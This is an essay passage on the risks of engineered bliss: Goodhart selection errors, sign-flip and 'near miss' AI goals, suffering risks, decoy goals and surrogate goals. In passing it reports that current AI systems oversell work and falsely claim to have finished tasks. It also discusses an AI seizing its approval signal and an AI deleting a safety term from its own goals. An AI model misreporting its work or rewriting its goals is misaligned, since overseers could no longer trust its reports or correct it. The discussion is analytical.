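When errors are normally distributed, very large ones almost never happen. If a normally distributed quantity is at least 4 standard deviations above its average, the chance that it is at least 5 above is less than 1 percent. Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values much more often. If the chance of exceeding a given size fell with the square of the size, for instance, an error above 4 units would have a 64 percent chance of also being above 5.

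Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens when someone accepts only very high scores and the errors are independent of the true value but have sufficiently heavier tails. As the lowest acceptable score $t$ rises without limit,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[v \mid u \ge t] = m$$

An enormous score requires an enormous true value, an enormous error, or a combination of the two. If enormous errors are much more common than enormous true values, almost all the top-scoring designs have high scores because of error. The error is unrelated to the true value, so these designs are on average no better than one picked at random from the same class, even if the builder has searched as hard as possible.

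If the class average is zero, either no design in the class feels anything or the good and bad designs cancel out, in which case the chosen design might still be very bad. If the average is negative, the builder should expect suffering.

A crude example shows how the result changes as the builder becomes more selective. It uses the same class as before, with $m = -10$ and normal errors, except that one design in 10,000 scores 100 on the measure regardless of how it feels.

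| Lowest score the builder accepts | Share of accepted designs that fooled the measure | Average true valence of accepted designs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | +3 |
| 30 | 4% | +11 |
| 40 | 33% | +8 |
| 50 | 90% | −7 |
| 90 | Practically all | −10 |

Moderate selection gives good results, but stricter selection gives pain, even though the builder's figures would improve steadily throughout. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post on the same mathematics, describes a similar rise and fall when the error is smooth and heavy-tailed.

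*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough limit on how selective a builder can be when errors have very heavy tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top 49 percent of designs can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent. Choosing the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995, and a builder who picks one design from a million is ten thousand times more selective than that.

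Not every measure has such errors. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two existing reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some of them random. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, which suggests that the errors were not heavy-tailed, though the researchers could not search every possible text. A builder could plot the scores of candidate designs in the same way, and a few extremely high scores would be a warning.

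Some theories of consciousness seem likely to produce very high scores. The Φ of Aaronson's matrix multiplier grows in proportion to its size, so it is easy to raise its score by making it larger. If he is right that it feels nothing, a measure that gave Φ a large weight could be wrong by any amount.

### When the worst designs get the best scores

As long as the errors are independent of true valence, choosing a high-scoring design is never worse on average than choosing at random. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise and notes that the guarantee fails once the errors depend on the true value, even if the measure is right on average for every kind of design.

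El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an extreme case in which measurement errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but have the heaviest tails for the worst options. As the required score rises, the expected true value of the options that reach it falls without limit. A builder who chose designs by such a measure of pleasure would be selecting for the most painful ones.

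This can happen with ordinary bell curves as well. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the normal case to errors that vary together with the goal. If $c$ is the covariance between the two, which is negative when worse designs tend to get more flattering errors, the expected valence changes with each extra point of score by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error}) + 2c}$$

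When $c$ is 0, this equals $b$. Suppose, with invented values, that the variance of valence is 100, the variance of the errors is 400 and $c$ is −150. The result is −50/200 = −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers the expected valence by a quarter of a point. If the class average is −10, a design that scores 30 has an expected valence of −20. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, in which case the goal keeps rising with the score, but a builder with a poor theory of valence can't rely on that assumption.

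A measure of pleasure based on attention would give a high score to a gruesome accident, and one based on persistence would give a high score to the woman with the electrode in her thalamus. Both measures work for ordinary pleasures, but they overestimate pleasure most where intense distress looks like intense pleasure from outside.

Kwa and colleagues give a milder example, in which the measure is perfect for very good and very bad designs and noisy only for nearly neutral ones. Every very high score then comes from overrating a nearly neutral design, so hard selection gives a valence of about zero. A builder may have such a measure if they can easily recognise joy and agony but struggle to tell what a barely conscious machine feels.

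Experiments with language models suggest that a proxy reward's errors depend on the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that as models trained harder against a proxy reward, the "gold" reward, which stood in for the true one, did not keep rising steadily with the proxy. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce that pattern. Since existing reward models don't seem to have heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues suggest that their errors depend on the quality of the text, so the features that wrongly raise the reward model's score also tend to make the text worse.

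A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* found its independence assumption implausible in general. People choose a proxy because it works in familiar conditions. Smiles would indicate almost nothing in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans, and random noise is a poor model of that change. The objection is convincing for hedonium, because researchers would have to develop proxies on brains and apply them to objects that resemble brains less and less as the search goes on. *Embedded Agency* calls this extremal Goodhart and warns that the change can be sharp, with little notice.

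The builder should expect the class average if the proxy becomes unrelated to valence outside familiar conditions, and something worse than that average if the two become negatively related.

### One mistake, copied a trillion times

Copies of one blissful design all share any error in the theory that selected it, so their errors don't cancel out. In a batch of a million bolts, by contrast, some will be slightly too long and others slightly too short, and the average will be close to the specification. Examining a second copy of the design won't reveal the error, because the theory will give it the same wrong score.

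The earlier design with a score of 30 has an expected valence of +10 and an 8 percent chance of suffering. If the builder fills a region with copies of it, there is a 92 percent chance that every copy feels good and an 8 percent chance that every copy suffers. If the builder instead divides the region equally among a hundred different designs that all score 30 and have independent errors, the total valence would almost certainly be positive, but about eight of the designs would probably suffer.

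Filling a region with copies of one design gives the same expected pleasure and the same expected suffering as filling it with many different designs. Copies carry a small risk that the whole region suffers, while variety makes it nearly certain that some part of it does.

In practice, variety would protect the total less than this calculation suggests. If all hundred designs were scored using one theory, they would share any mistake in it. Suppose half the variance of the remaining errors is common to all the designs. The standard deviation of the region's average valence would then fall only from about 7 to 5, and adding more designs would not reduce it further. The region would still have about a 2 percent chance of containing more pain than pleasure.

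### Is pain as cheap to produce as pleasure?

How bad a failed region could be depends on how much pain matter can produce per joule. Shulman's default guess, based on symmetry, is that a joule can produce as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium. If pleasure and pain need to be accessible to reflection, influence decisions and connect with memory, these requirements are similar for both, so the hardware for each should take about the same resources.

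The worst pains people experience seem much stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman attributes this to evolution. A deadly injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while a single sex act adds far less to its reproductive success, so the injury hurts more than the sex pleases. Hedonium does not have to guide an animal's behavior, so an engineer could set its pleasure to the maximum.

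Shulman concluded that if the two rates are equal, a traditional hedonistic utilitarian can welcome the settlement of the galaxy as long as people make moderately more hedonium than dolorium, which even weak benevolence might ensure. But if the rates are equal, a builder who makes a complete sign error could create as much pain in a region as the pleasure it was meant to contain.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) objected that nobody can assess whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient without saying what a unit of either is. He compared it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, measured in "fearons" and "pridons" per joule. One candidate for a unit is the smallest difference in feeling that a subject can notice. But it is unclear what would count as a noticeable difference in future hardware, and a machine designed to pack in as many as possible could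 produce a great many without suffering severely, so counting them might seem to overstate its suffering. Shulman also mentions agents' choices and the number of neuron-equivalents involved as evidence of symmetry. Knutsson replies that comparing neurons requires a pleasure and a pain already known to be equal in quantity.

He also points out that Shulman's figures are rates and don't measure intensity. A hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest total pleasure, which might come from an immense number of mild pleasures. If so, a reversed version might contain an immense number of mild discomforts, with nobody in agony. Its total suffering could equal that of a region full of agony, but people who care most about extreme suffering would see the two very differently.

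Shulman's comparison leaves out the resources needed to design and build the hardware, and Knutsson thinks pain hardware might take fewer resources or be easier to make even if both kinds ran equally efficiently. In a region that runs for millions of years, a difference in the initial resources would hardly affect the total. The difference matters more for the chance of failure, because if painful structures are simpler than pleasant ones, a builder who searches through simple structures will find more of the painful kind, and the class average $m$ will be lower.

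Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, doubts that suffering has an equally intense opposite. He questions what justifies the words "by symmetry" in Shulman's argument, and cites the ancient Epicurean view that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. On a related modern view, needs and cravings drive people, and what feels like positive pleasure is relief from them, so no state is better than a perfectly undisturbed one.

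If that is right, hedonium is impossible, at least in the sense Shulman intended. The best a builder could achieve would be a region of minds free of dissatisfaction, which would be no better than an empty region. Any chance of suffering would therefore make the project worse in expectation than building nothing.

Many people will find such a ceiling hard to accept, because someone who isn't craving anything can notice the smell of roses and seem to feel better than before. Vinding points to the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many kinds of intense bliss and still denies that pleasure is a positive state. This is evidence, but it is one man's interpretation of his own experience. Vinding argues more convincingly that most people have never come close to either the greatest possible pleasure or the worst possible suffering, so they could be underestimating both.

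Tomasik thinks happiness and suffering are roughly symmetric as algorithms, though he gives preventing extreme suffering much more moral weight than creating happiness. In his breakdown of an intense experience, the brain detects a stimulus, judges it good or bad, becomes more or less inclined to repeat what led to it, stores a strong memory, thinks "this is wonderful" or "this is awful", and plans how to prolong the experience or end it. Most of these steps have a counterpart with the sign reversed. Stress hormones and a racing heart have no exact opposites, but he doubts that bodily changes account for most of what makes suffering bad.

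He concedes that the line between good and bad is arbitrary in a simple reinforcement learner, so the zero point is missing here too. He also warns that a computer can print the statement that an experience would be worth torture, but the statement means something only if it reflects the processes behind the experience.

Tomasik's comparison seems the most useful of these arguments because it compares mechanisms instead of undefined units. It also gives a builder reason to worry, because the more closely suffering mirrors happiness step by step, the fewer changes it takes to turn an efficient design for one into an efficient design for the other.

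### Suffering on purpose and suffering by accident

Even if dolorium is as efficient at producing suffering as Shulman thinks, most failures would be far less efficient. He expected computing hardware optimised for other tasks to matter orders of magnitude less than hedonium or dolorium. When pain is a by-product of some other task, much of the hardware is doing something else, and the pain is unlikely to be as intense as an engineer could make it. Any suffering in the machinery that powers and repairs a blissful region would be a by-product of this kind. Vinding adds that competition might keep intense suffering useful as a motivator, as it apparently has been for animals, so by-product suffering need not be mild.

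A region that fails because of a wrong theory also produces suffering as a by-product. Its design is chosen for a property that has nothing to do with feeling, so whatever it feels is accidental, and the valence of that feeling should be about average for designs of its class.

A sign error in the search is much worse, because the search then selects for the most painful design. Nobody intends the pain, but its density could approach that of dolorium. A good design with a small defect would probably fall in between. Its suffering could be dense because it would keep the efficient, uninterrupted structure meant for bliss, but it would not have been selected for being as painful as possible. Tomasik's malformed minds belong in this group.

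People could also make dense suffering deliberately. A commenter on Shulman's post argued that hedonium is most likely to exist where powerful groups want to produce pleasure, and that rivals could extort resources from those same groups by threatening to create extreme pain. The amounts of hedonium and dolorium would then tend to rise together. Another commenter asked whether promises of extreme pleasure might be just as common as threats.

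The difference in density can matter more than the difference in likelihood. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has a one-in-five chance of producing by-product suffering at one ten-thousandth of the density of dolorium, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a sign error that produces suffering at full density. As fractions of what a region of dolorium would contain, the expected suffering is

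$$0.2 \times 0.0001 = 0.00002 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.001 \times 1 = 0.001$$

The sign error is 200 times less likely than by-product suffering but contributes 50 times as much expected suffering. Doubt about whether the hardware is conscious would reduce both expected amounts in the same proportion. A builder who made by-product suffering a hundred times less likely would remove less than 2 percent of the total expected suffering.

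## Why might a nearly right goal be worse than a wholly wrong one?

A builder who wanted paperclips instead of pleasure would have no valence score for a bug to reverse and no theory of happiness to get slightly wrong. Brian Tomasik used this difference to argue, in his Reducing Suffering essay on near misses, that making an AI's goals more like human ones can, over some range, make the future worse by human standards. David Althaus had explained the idea in 2014, two years before he and Lukas Gloor wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that defined s-risks.

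### From paperclips to miserable minds

Human values are a tiny fraction of possible goals. An AI with almost any other goal would be indifferent to minds. If it wanted paperclips, it would fill the space it could reach with them, and people would lose everything they cared about, but the paperclips would feel nothing.

Suppose the designers move the AI's goal towards human values. At some point the AI starts to value the existence of minds, and it creates a great many. They resemble the creatures humans sympathise with, so they can probably suffer. If the AI has misunderstood what makes their lives go well, some or all of them will be miserable, and the AI will have no reason to change that. An AI that valued only paperclips would not have set out to create them.

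The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* makes a similar point about training. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so most training failures should produce an AI that doesn't seek it. Training that almost succeeds produces an AI for which suffering matters a great deal, and one more error could make the AI pursue suffering instead of avoiding it. The Center's example is the GPT-2 bug.

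People also cause near misses of this kind. Tomasik cites a tradition, linked to Buddhism, of freeing doomed animals out of compassion. It has become a trade in which people buy animals to release them, and the process can injure or kill the animals. In one case, Buddhist organisations ordered birds in bulk while hunters waited to recapture and resell them. None of this would happen if people didn't care about animals. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes, but he thinks this could change in a future where the possible harm is far larger.

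### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

In the scenario that Tomasik calls SignFlip, humans give an AI a function $V$ that scores every possible future perfectly according to their values, and tell it to maximise $V$. He assumes for the example that humanity has one consistent set of values. A cosmic ray then flips the sign in the computer's memory, and the AI maximises $-V$. The best future under $-V$ is the worst under $V$, so the AI would fill every galaxy within reach with torment, death and whatever else people regard as evil.

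The more accurately $V$ captures human values, the more harm a reversed AI could do. If most of humanity doesn't care about insects, $V$ leaves them out, and the reversed AI has no reason to hurt them. Persuading humanity that insects matter therefore makes it more likely that a reversed AI would torment astronomical numbers of them.

Tomasik hopes the scenario is unrealistic and suggests ways to prevent it. Error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and several teams could write down $V$ independently, which should expose a stray minus sign in any one version. But people do make mistakes that reverse their meaning. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether an emailed warning about his account was genuine. A staff member, Charles Delavan, replied that it was "a legitimate email", and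 hackers got into the account. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate", and even a reply of pure gibberish would have been safer than the one he sent.

In MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it makes are a bit abnormal. The creatures might have depression, anxiety or schizophrenia severe enough to make their lives very bad. Tomasik expects the suffering to be far less dense than in SignFlip, though he still finds the prospect terrifying.

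MisconfiguredMinds is a closer model of failed hedonium than SignFlip. Its AI sincerely tries to make happy minds but makes something close to them instead, as a builder with a slightly wrong theory of valence would. SignFlip needs an accurate $V$, since reversing an inaccurate one would not reliably lead to the worst outcome, and a builder whose theory of pleasure is wrong has no accurate $V$ to reverse. MisconfiguredMinds differs from failed hedonium mainly in that Tomasik's malformed creatures have something like human brains and could presumably complain, unlike a stripped-down blissful unit.

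Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, discuss the same sort of failure, using Bostrom's term "flawed realisation". The AI's goal mostly matches human values but contains a flaw that drastically changes the outcome.

Tobias Baumann, whose criticisms prompted parts of Tomasik's essay, sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of some other aim, agential ones are intentional, and natural ones involve no agent. The Center's guide puts near misses in the agential group, along with sadistic dictators and wars between AIs. That fits SignFlip, where the AI is trying to produce suffering. MisconfiguredMinds seems to belong in the incidental group, since the AI wants the minds to be happy. Measures against cruelty or conflict would therefore do little about a well-meaning builder with a wrong theory.

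The more efficiently a computer could produce happy minds, the more suffering a near miss would cause. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude count the computing power needed to simulate one human could simulate 28 cows. Many animal advocates value a cow at more than a twenty-eighth of a human. By their standards, a computer running cows would hold more value than one running humans if the cows were happy, and more suffering if they were malformed. Tomasik applies the same reasoning to campaigns for the moral standing of digital minds, because a civilisation that cared only about biological minds would have room for fewer of them than of digital ones. Hedonium would be the extreme case, because it is meant to produce as much happiness as possible from its resources.

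### One in a million

Tomasik uses SignFlip to ask whether giving an AI a concern for suffering could do more harm than good. Let 1 stand for the most suffering that the reachable universe could contain, and suppose that by default the future will contain $s = 10^{-6}$, a millionth of that. An AI that minimises suffering can remove that millionth at best. If a sign error negates its goal, it will produce the full amount. With a chance $p$ of negation, the expected suffering is

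$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p$$

This exceeds the default whenever $p$ is greater than $s$, which is one in a million. If the chance of negation were two in a million, the AI would do exactly what its designers wanted in 999,998 cases out of a million, and expected suffering would still be twice the default.

The threshold is the same for people with little influence. Someone who campaigns for AI to care about suffering might raise the chance that it does by only one in a thousand, but that reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm by the same factor. Whether the campaign does more good than harm still depends on how often the goal would end up reversed compared with how often it would end up intact.

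By contrast, a sign error matters little to someone who wants more of something rare. The future will probably contain very few paperclips compared with the number an AI could make, so an AI that minimised paperclips by mistake would remove almost nothing. Happiness is rare in the same sense. Tomasik calls the view that only happiness matters "positive utilitarianism", and half-jokes that its safety under SignFlip may be the only good argument for it.

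The table extends his calculation to goals that count both happiness and suffering, assuming that each is at a millionth of its maximum by default. It shows gains and losses measured by the goal's own standards.

| What the goal counts | Gain if the goal works | Loss if a sign error negates it | Harmful once the chance of negation exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only happiness | Almost 1 | 0.000001 | 99.9999% |
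| Happiness and suffering equally | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Suffering ten times as much | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Suffering a thousand times as much | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Only suffering | 0.000001 | Almost 1 | 0.0001% |

A negative utilitarian who feared SignFlip would be no safer giving the AI a classical utilitarian goal instead. Both goals have the same worst outcome, a universe with as much suffering as possible and no happiness, so reversing either one would lead there. The two views' thresholds differ so much only because classical utilitarians have far more to gain if nothing goes wrong.

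MisconfiguredMinds changes which goal is safest. An AI that only wanted to reduce suffering would not create vast numbers of happy minds, so it couldn't create malformed ones by mistake. An AI that counted only happiness would create vast numbers of minds and would not care if some were in pain. A hedonium builder has this second kind of goal, which is safest under SignFlip but offers no protection against malformed minds.

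Suppose, with invented numbers, that malformed minds suffer at a thousandth of the greatest possible density, and that the chance of making them is 1 percent. The expected suffering is 10⁻⁵ of the maximum, ten times Tomasik's default, so a negative utilitarian would reject the project. A classical utilitarian would give the risk almost no weight, because a 1 percent chance of losing 0.001 is tiny compared with a 99 percent chance of gaining 1.

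The default of a millionth is a guess, and the threshold for a suffering-only goal rises and falls with it. If the future would otherwise contain 1 percent of all possible suffering, the threshold would be a 1 percent chance of negation. Nobody has a good estimate of either number. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence* (2018), Kaj Sotala said it was impossible to give real probability estimates for s-risks, though he found them plausible.

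Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. He suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good, at least among people who might research problems like this one. He is less sure that anyone should try to build that concern into an AI.

### The curve of near-miss risk

Tomasik thinks near-miss risk rises and then falls as people do more alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The pattern resembles the Laffer curve in economics, where tax revenue is zero at a rate of 0 percent, very low at 100 percent because people have no reason to earn, and highest somewhere in between. With no research, the result is something like a paperclip AI, and near-miss risk is close to zero. With perfect research, the AI shares human values fully and the risk is zero again. The risk peaks somewhere between the two, so more research could raise or lower it,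 depending on which side of the peak the world is on.

An invented model shows what determines where the peak falls. Suppose the designers must get one thing right for the AI to care about minds at all, and $n$ further things right for those minds to be happy. Suppose also that they get each thing right with the same probability $x$, independently of the others. The chance of a near miss, where the AI makes minds but gets at least one detail of them wrong, is

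$$x\,(1 - x^{n})$$

| Chance of getting each thing right | Near-miss risk with one further thing | Near-miss risk with ten further things |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 71% |
| 90% | 9% | 59% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

If a good future depends on many details, the risk of a near miss peaks higher and later as designers improve. With ten further details, progress increases the risk until the designers get each one right about 79 percent of the time. Engineered bliss looks simpler than a full human utopia because the builder wants only pleasure. That should lower the peak, but nearly all the risk then comes from getting wrong what makes an experience pleasant, which researchers don't yet know.

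The model depends on the details being independent. If one insight solved them all, designers would get everything right or everything wrong, and near misses would never happen. Some failures do look all or nothing. For example, an AI trained to win human approval might learn to seize the approval signal and fill the universe with copies of it, leaving no one alive.

However, near misses could be rare among all possible outcomes and still common among futures that contain minds. Suppose 85 percent of possible AIs were indifferent, 10 percent fully aligned and 5 percent near misses. If the indifferent ones made no minds, a third of the futures with minds would be near misses.

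Tomasik does not conclude that people should do less alignment research. The curve covers only one risk, and on many moral views the research has a large upside, because without it no AI would try to make anyone happy. He thinks people who worry about near misses could do more by working specifically on avoiding them, for instance through Yudkowsky's proposal to keep AI designs far from ones that would pursue suffering.

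Others who work on s-risks disagree about how strongly to support alignment research in general. Sotala and Gloor recommend it, because most humans don't want vast suffering and an aligned superintelligence could prevent it. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that alignment could stop an uncontrolled AI from running huge numbers of suffering computations. But in its guide, the Center calls the research unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks, partly because of near misses. An AI with ordinary human values might also spread life without preventing the suffering in it, and cruel people might gain control of a powerful and obedient AI.

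Whether more research would now raise or lower near-miss risk depends on how aligned AI already is, and people disagree about that. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes a view common among AI company employees, that current systems genuinely try to do what they should. On difficult tasks, these systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he expected, but still estimates existential risk from AI at 5 percent or more.

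A model that falsely claims to have finished a job may be careless or dishonest, but that doesn't show whether a far more powerful successor with similar flaws would make malformed minds or no minds at all. So we can't use this evidence to determine how close to right a goal must be to produce the worst outcome.

### Would an indifferent AI leave space empty of feeling?

The case for preferring the paperclip AI depends on its universe containing little suffering, which Tomasik doubts. A paperclip AI might simulate people and animals in unbearable pain as part of some useful calculation, and it would have no reason to avoid this. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might share enough human values to avoid the very worst agonies, such as torture or being eaten alive. He therefore doesn't think it obvious that near-miss AIs would cause more suffering overall.

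Sotala and Gloor describe how an indifferent AI could create suffering. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI that needs billions of worker robots might therefore build ones that feel pain and perhaps little else. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI that tightly controlled its workers would have more use for the reactions than for the friendships. It might also simulate conscious beings for research, and any simulations of evolution would repeat the suffering of wild animals.

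Althaus and Gloor argue in their Center on Long-Term Risk essay that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds whenever doing so helped its goals even slightly. They compare it to natural selection, an indifferent process that has already filled the world with suffering animals. They concede that an indifferent AI might create happy minds by accident but, like Gwern, suspect that accidents would more often produce suffering.

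How much suffering a paperclip universe would contain depends on how simple a system can be and still suffer. If simple control programs can suffer, the factories and space probes might contain an enormous amount. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, they might contain very little. Even if simple programs can suffer, most of the matter would be inert paperclips. A failed region of hedonium would have no such inert matter, because the builder would have tried to make all of it feel something.

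Tomasik's other reason for doubt is that many near-miss AIs would misunderstand sentience and create far less of it than an aligned AI would, and therefore perhaps less suffering. Similarly, a builder of engineered bliss with a wrong theory of valence could avoid causing suffering if a wrong theory of consciousness led them to make matter that feels nothing.

He still thinks SignFlip, or something more realistic but close to it, might be devastating enough to make near misses the greater danger even if it is very unlikely. But he says he doesn't know enough about the topic to have a firm opinion.

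### What would perfect alignment be aligned to?

Near-miss risk falls to zero at the far end of the curve only if there is a correct goal for the AI to have. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human intentions and values do not define a single, fixed target. If that is right, the far end of the curve may not exist, and some near-miss risk would remain however much research people did. The paper also argues that AI systems that are each well aligned can still do harm as a group.

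Sotala and Gloor worry about which values an AI would learn from the human record. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, and they considered preventing these more important than relieving the mother's pain. An AI might give too much weight to views like these, or to the long human habit of enjoying cruelty. Sotala and Gloor conclude that small changes to a recipe for utopia could lead to far more suffering than an AI with completely alien goals would cause.

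Tomasik thinks human values are less likely than an AI's to become terrible, because human brains are much alike and it is hard to imagine most people wanting as much suffering as physics allows. He admits that this protection is imperfect, since religious believers have for centuries accepted eternal torture as a just punishment. It would also be weak for matter engineered for bliss, because people respond instinctively to cries and faces, which a lattice of logic gates lacks.

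Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a parallel trade-off in *Misalignment or misuse?* Better alignment makes an AI less likely to act against its makers but can make it more useful to people who want to cause a catastrophe. They argue that some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid the trade-off, but that many current techniques plausibly make misuse more likely. The kind of alignment therefore matters as well as the amount, as it does with near misses.

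For engineered bliss, a lot depends on what the builder asks for. Suppose the builder tells an AI to maximise a formula, such as a measure of symmetry. If the formula is wrong, an AI that obeys perfectly will fill the region with whatever the formula favours, however it feels. An AI told instead to make something that feels good could correct the mistake if it understood valence better than the builder, but the builder would have no independent way to check that it had.

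## Can a design be kept away from its opposite?

An AI that maximises a function $V$ and an AI that maximises $-V$ differ by one minus sign. In the Arbital article *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky therefore proposes that an AI's design should be far from every design that would cause a hyperexistential catastrophe, meaning an outcome worse than killing everyone quickly and filling the universe with paperclips. Two designs are close if a simple accident, such as one flipped bit, would turn one into the other.

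Yudkowsky doesn't ask designers to keep the same distance from ordinary catastrophes, because he thinks nobody could. An AI strong enough to save the world would destroy it if someone removed its internal limits, so designers have to work close to that danger and prevent the errors. People already do this with calculators, since a machine that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very similar to one that gets −34, and nobody worries about it. Far fewer designs would lead to fates worse than death, because most simple goals would merely kill everyone. Designers can therefore stay far away from those designs, and he thinks even a tiny risk of something so bad is worth reducing.

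A hedonium builder starts out much closer. Any score that ranks structures by valence, from best to worst, also picks out the worst.

### A decoy at the bottom of the scale

Yudkowsky's first remedy is to add a term $W$ to the AI's goal $U$, so that $U = V + W$, where $V$ is what people care about. $W$ makes something harmless the worst possible outcome. His example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it. If a cosmic ray reverses the sign of $U$, the AI fills the universe with these papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

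An invented example shows how this works for a region of space, and where it fails.

| What fills the region | $V$ | $W$ | Goal intact, $V + W$ | Whole goal reversed, $-V - W$ | Only $V$ reversed, $-V + W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoy paper | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Suffering | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI makes whatever scores highest, which is bliss if its goal is intact and paper if the whole goal is reversed. But if the error reverses only $V$, the AI makes suffering, and the decoy doesn't prevent it. A LessWrong commenter also pointed out this gap.

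The GPT-2 bug shows another weakness. It reversed the judgement of good and bad but left a working penalty for unnatural text. In the earlier worked example, obscene text scored −8 and won because it was fluent. A decoy phrase as improbable as the gibberish would have needed a score of about −36 to beat the obscene text under the reversed scoring.

A hedonium builder could still use the trick with little effort. A program that searches for blissful structures could include one extra candidate, an inert block of some odd shape, and score it lower than any painful design. If a bug reversed the scores, the program would recommend the block, and the builder would know at once what had happened. The program would have to exempt the block from any test of whether a structure is conscious, or a reversed search would never choose it.

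None of this protects a builder whose theory of valence is wrong, because no sign has flipped and the search finds exactly what the builder specified.

### Why an AI might delete its decoy

Yudkowsky doubts that the decoy would survive in an AI that can revise its own goals. Such an AI regards the marked paper as the worst possible event, so it has a strong reason to stop anyone from making it. The only plausible makers are a reversed copy of itself or someone threatening it, and either would make the paper only because $W$ exists. By its own standards, the AI should therefore build a successor without $W$. The successor's worst outcome would again be real suffering. In Yudkowsky's terms, the goal is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with this goal would choose to change it.

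His repair is to choose a decoy event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. If the AI deleted $W$, such an event would still happen and the successor would stop trying to prevent it, so the AI has a reason to keep $W$. The weight on $W$ has to be high enough that a reversed AI would rather cause the decoy event than agony, and low enough that a working AI doesn't neglect everything else.

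Suppose a tonne of some rare crystal counts as twice as bad as a tonne of dolorium, and one tonne of it forms naturally in each galaxy. If a tonne of hedonium is as good as a tonne of dolorium is bad, the AI would give up at most two tonnes of hedonium per galaxy to prevent the crystal. That loss is trivial, but if the crystal turned out to be common and hard to prevent, the AI might use most of its resources to search for it.

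In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann prefers decoys that almost never occur naturally, so that they don't interfere with an agent's other aims. Yudkowsky's repair needs roughly the opposite. Baumann would prevent deletion by making the agent value its current goal for its own sake, though he admits that nobody knows how to implement this. A flat ban on changing goals might also block revisions the agent should make for other reasons.

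The deletion problem matters only if the AI can rewrite itself. An ordinary search program would leave the odd-shaped block on its list indefinitely.

### When the worst outcome becomes a threat

An explicit description of the worst outcome is also useful to blackmailers. If an AI values $V$ and can be made to give in, the most effective threat against it is to bring about the outcome with the lowest $V$. A civilisation known to love hedonium would have the same weakness, since a rival would know that it dreads dolorium most.

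Baumann also proposes decoys for this purpose and calls them surrogate goals. In his example, Bob could threaten to kill Alice unless she pays him. Alice changes her goals in advance so that she cares even more about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing. Bob then threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, so the method doesn't stop extortion, but nobody dies if Bob carries out his threat.

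For this to work, Bob has to believe that Alice has really changed. He must also have no reason to add a threat to her life, so Baumann suggests making Alice dislike larger spheres more, which would let Bob raise the stakes by adding platinum. Threatening to make a sphere should be about as attractive to Bob as threatening her life. If it is more attractive, Alice will face more extortion. If it is less attractive, Bob may punish her for the trick by targeting what she originally cared about. In a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as a key obstacle, since neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is.

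Researchers have tried a simple version with language-model agents, getting them to respond to a threat to burn money as they would to a threat to spend it on harming the person they represent. Further training and extra software around the model both worked better than written instructions.

Baumann also describes a bolder variant in which the surrogate goal is to prevent something wonderful. A blackmailer who carried out a threat against someone who values hedonium would then have to make hedonium. He calls this variant especially brittle. It would also depend on a correct theory of bliss, since a blackmailer who used a false one might create real suffering.

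### Leaving the worst states out

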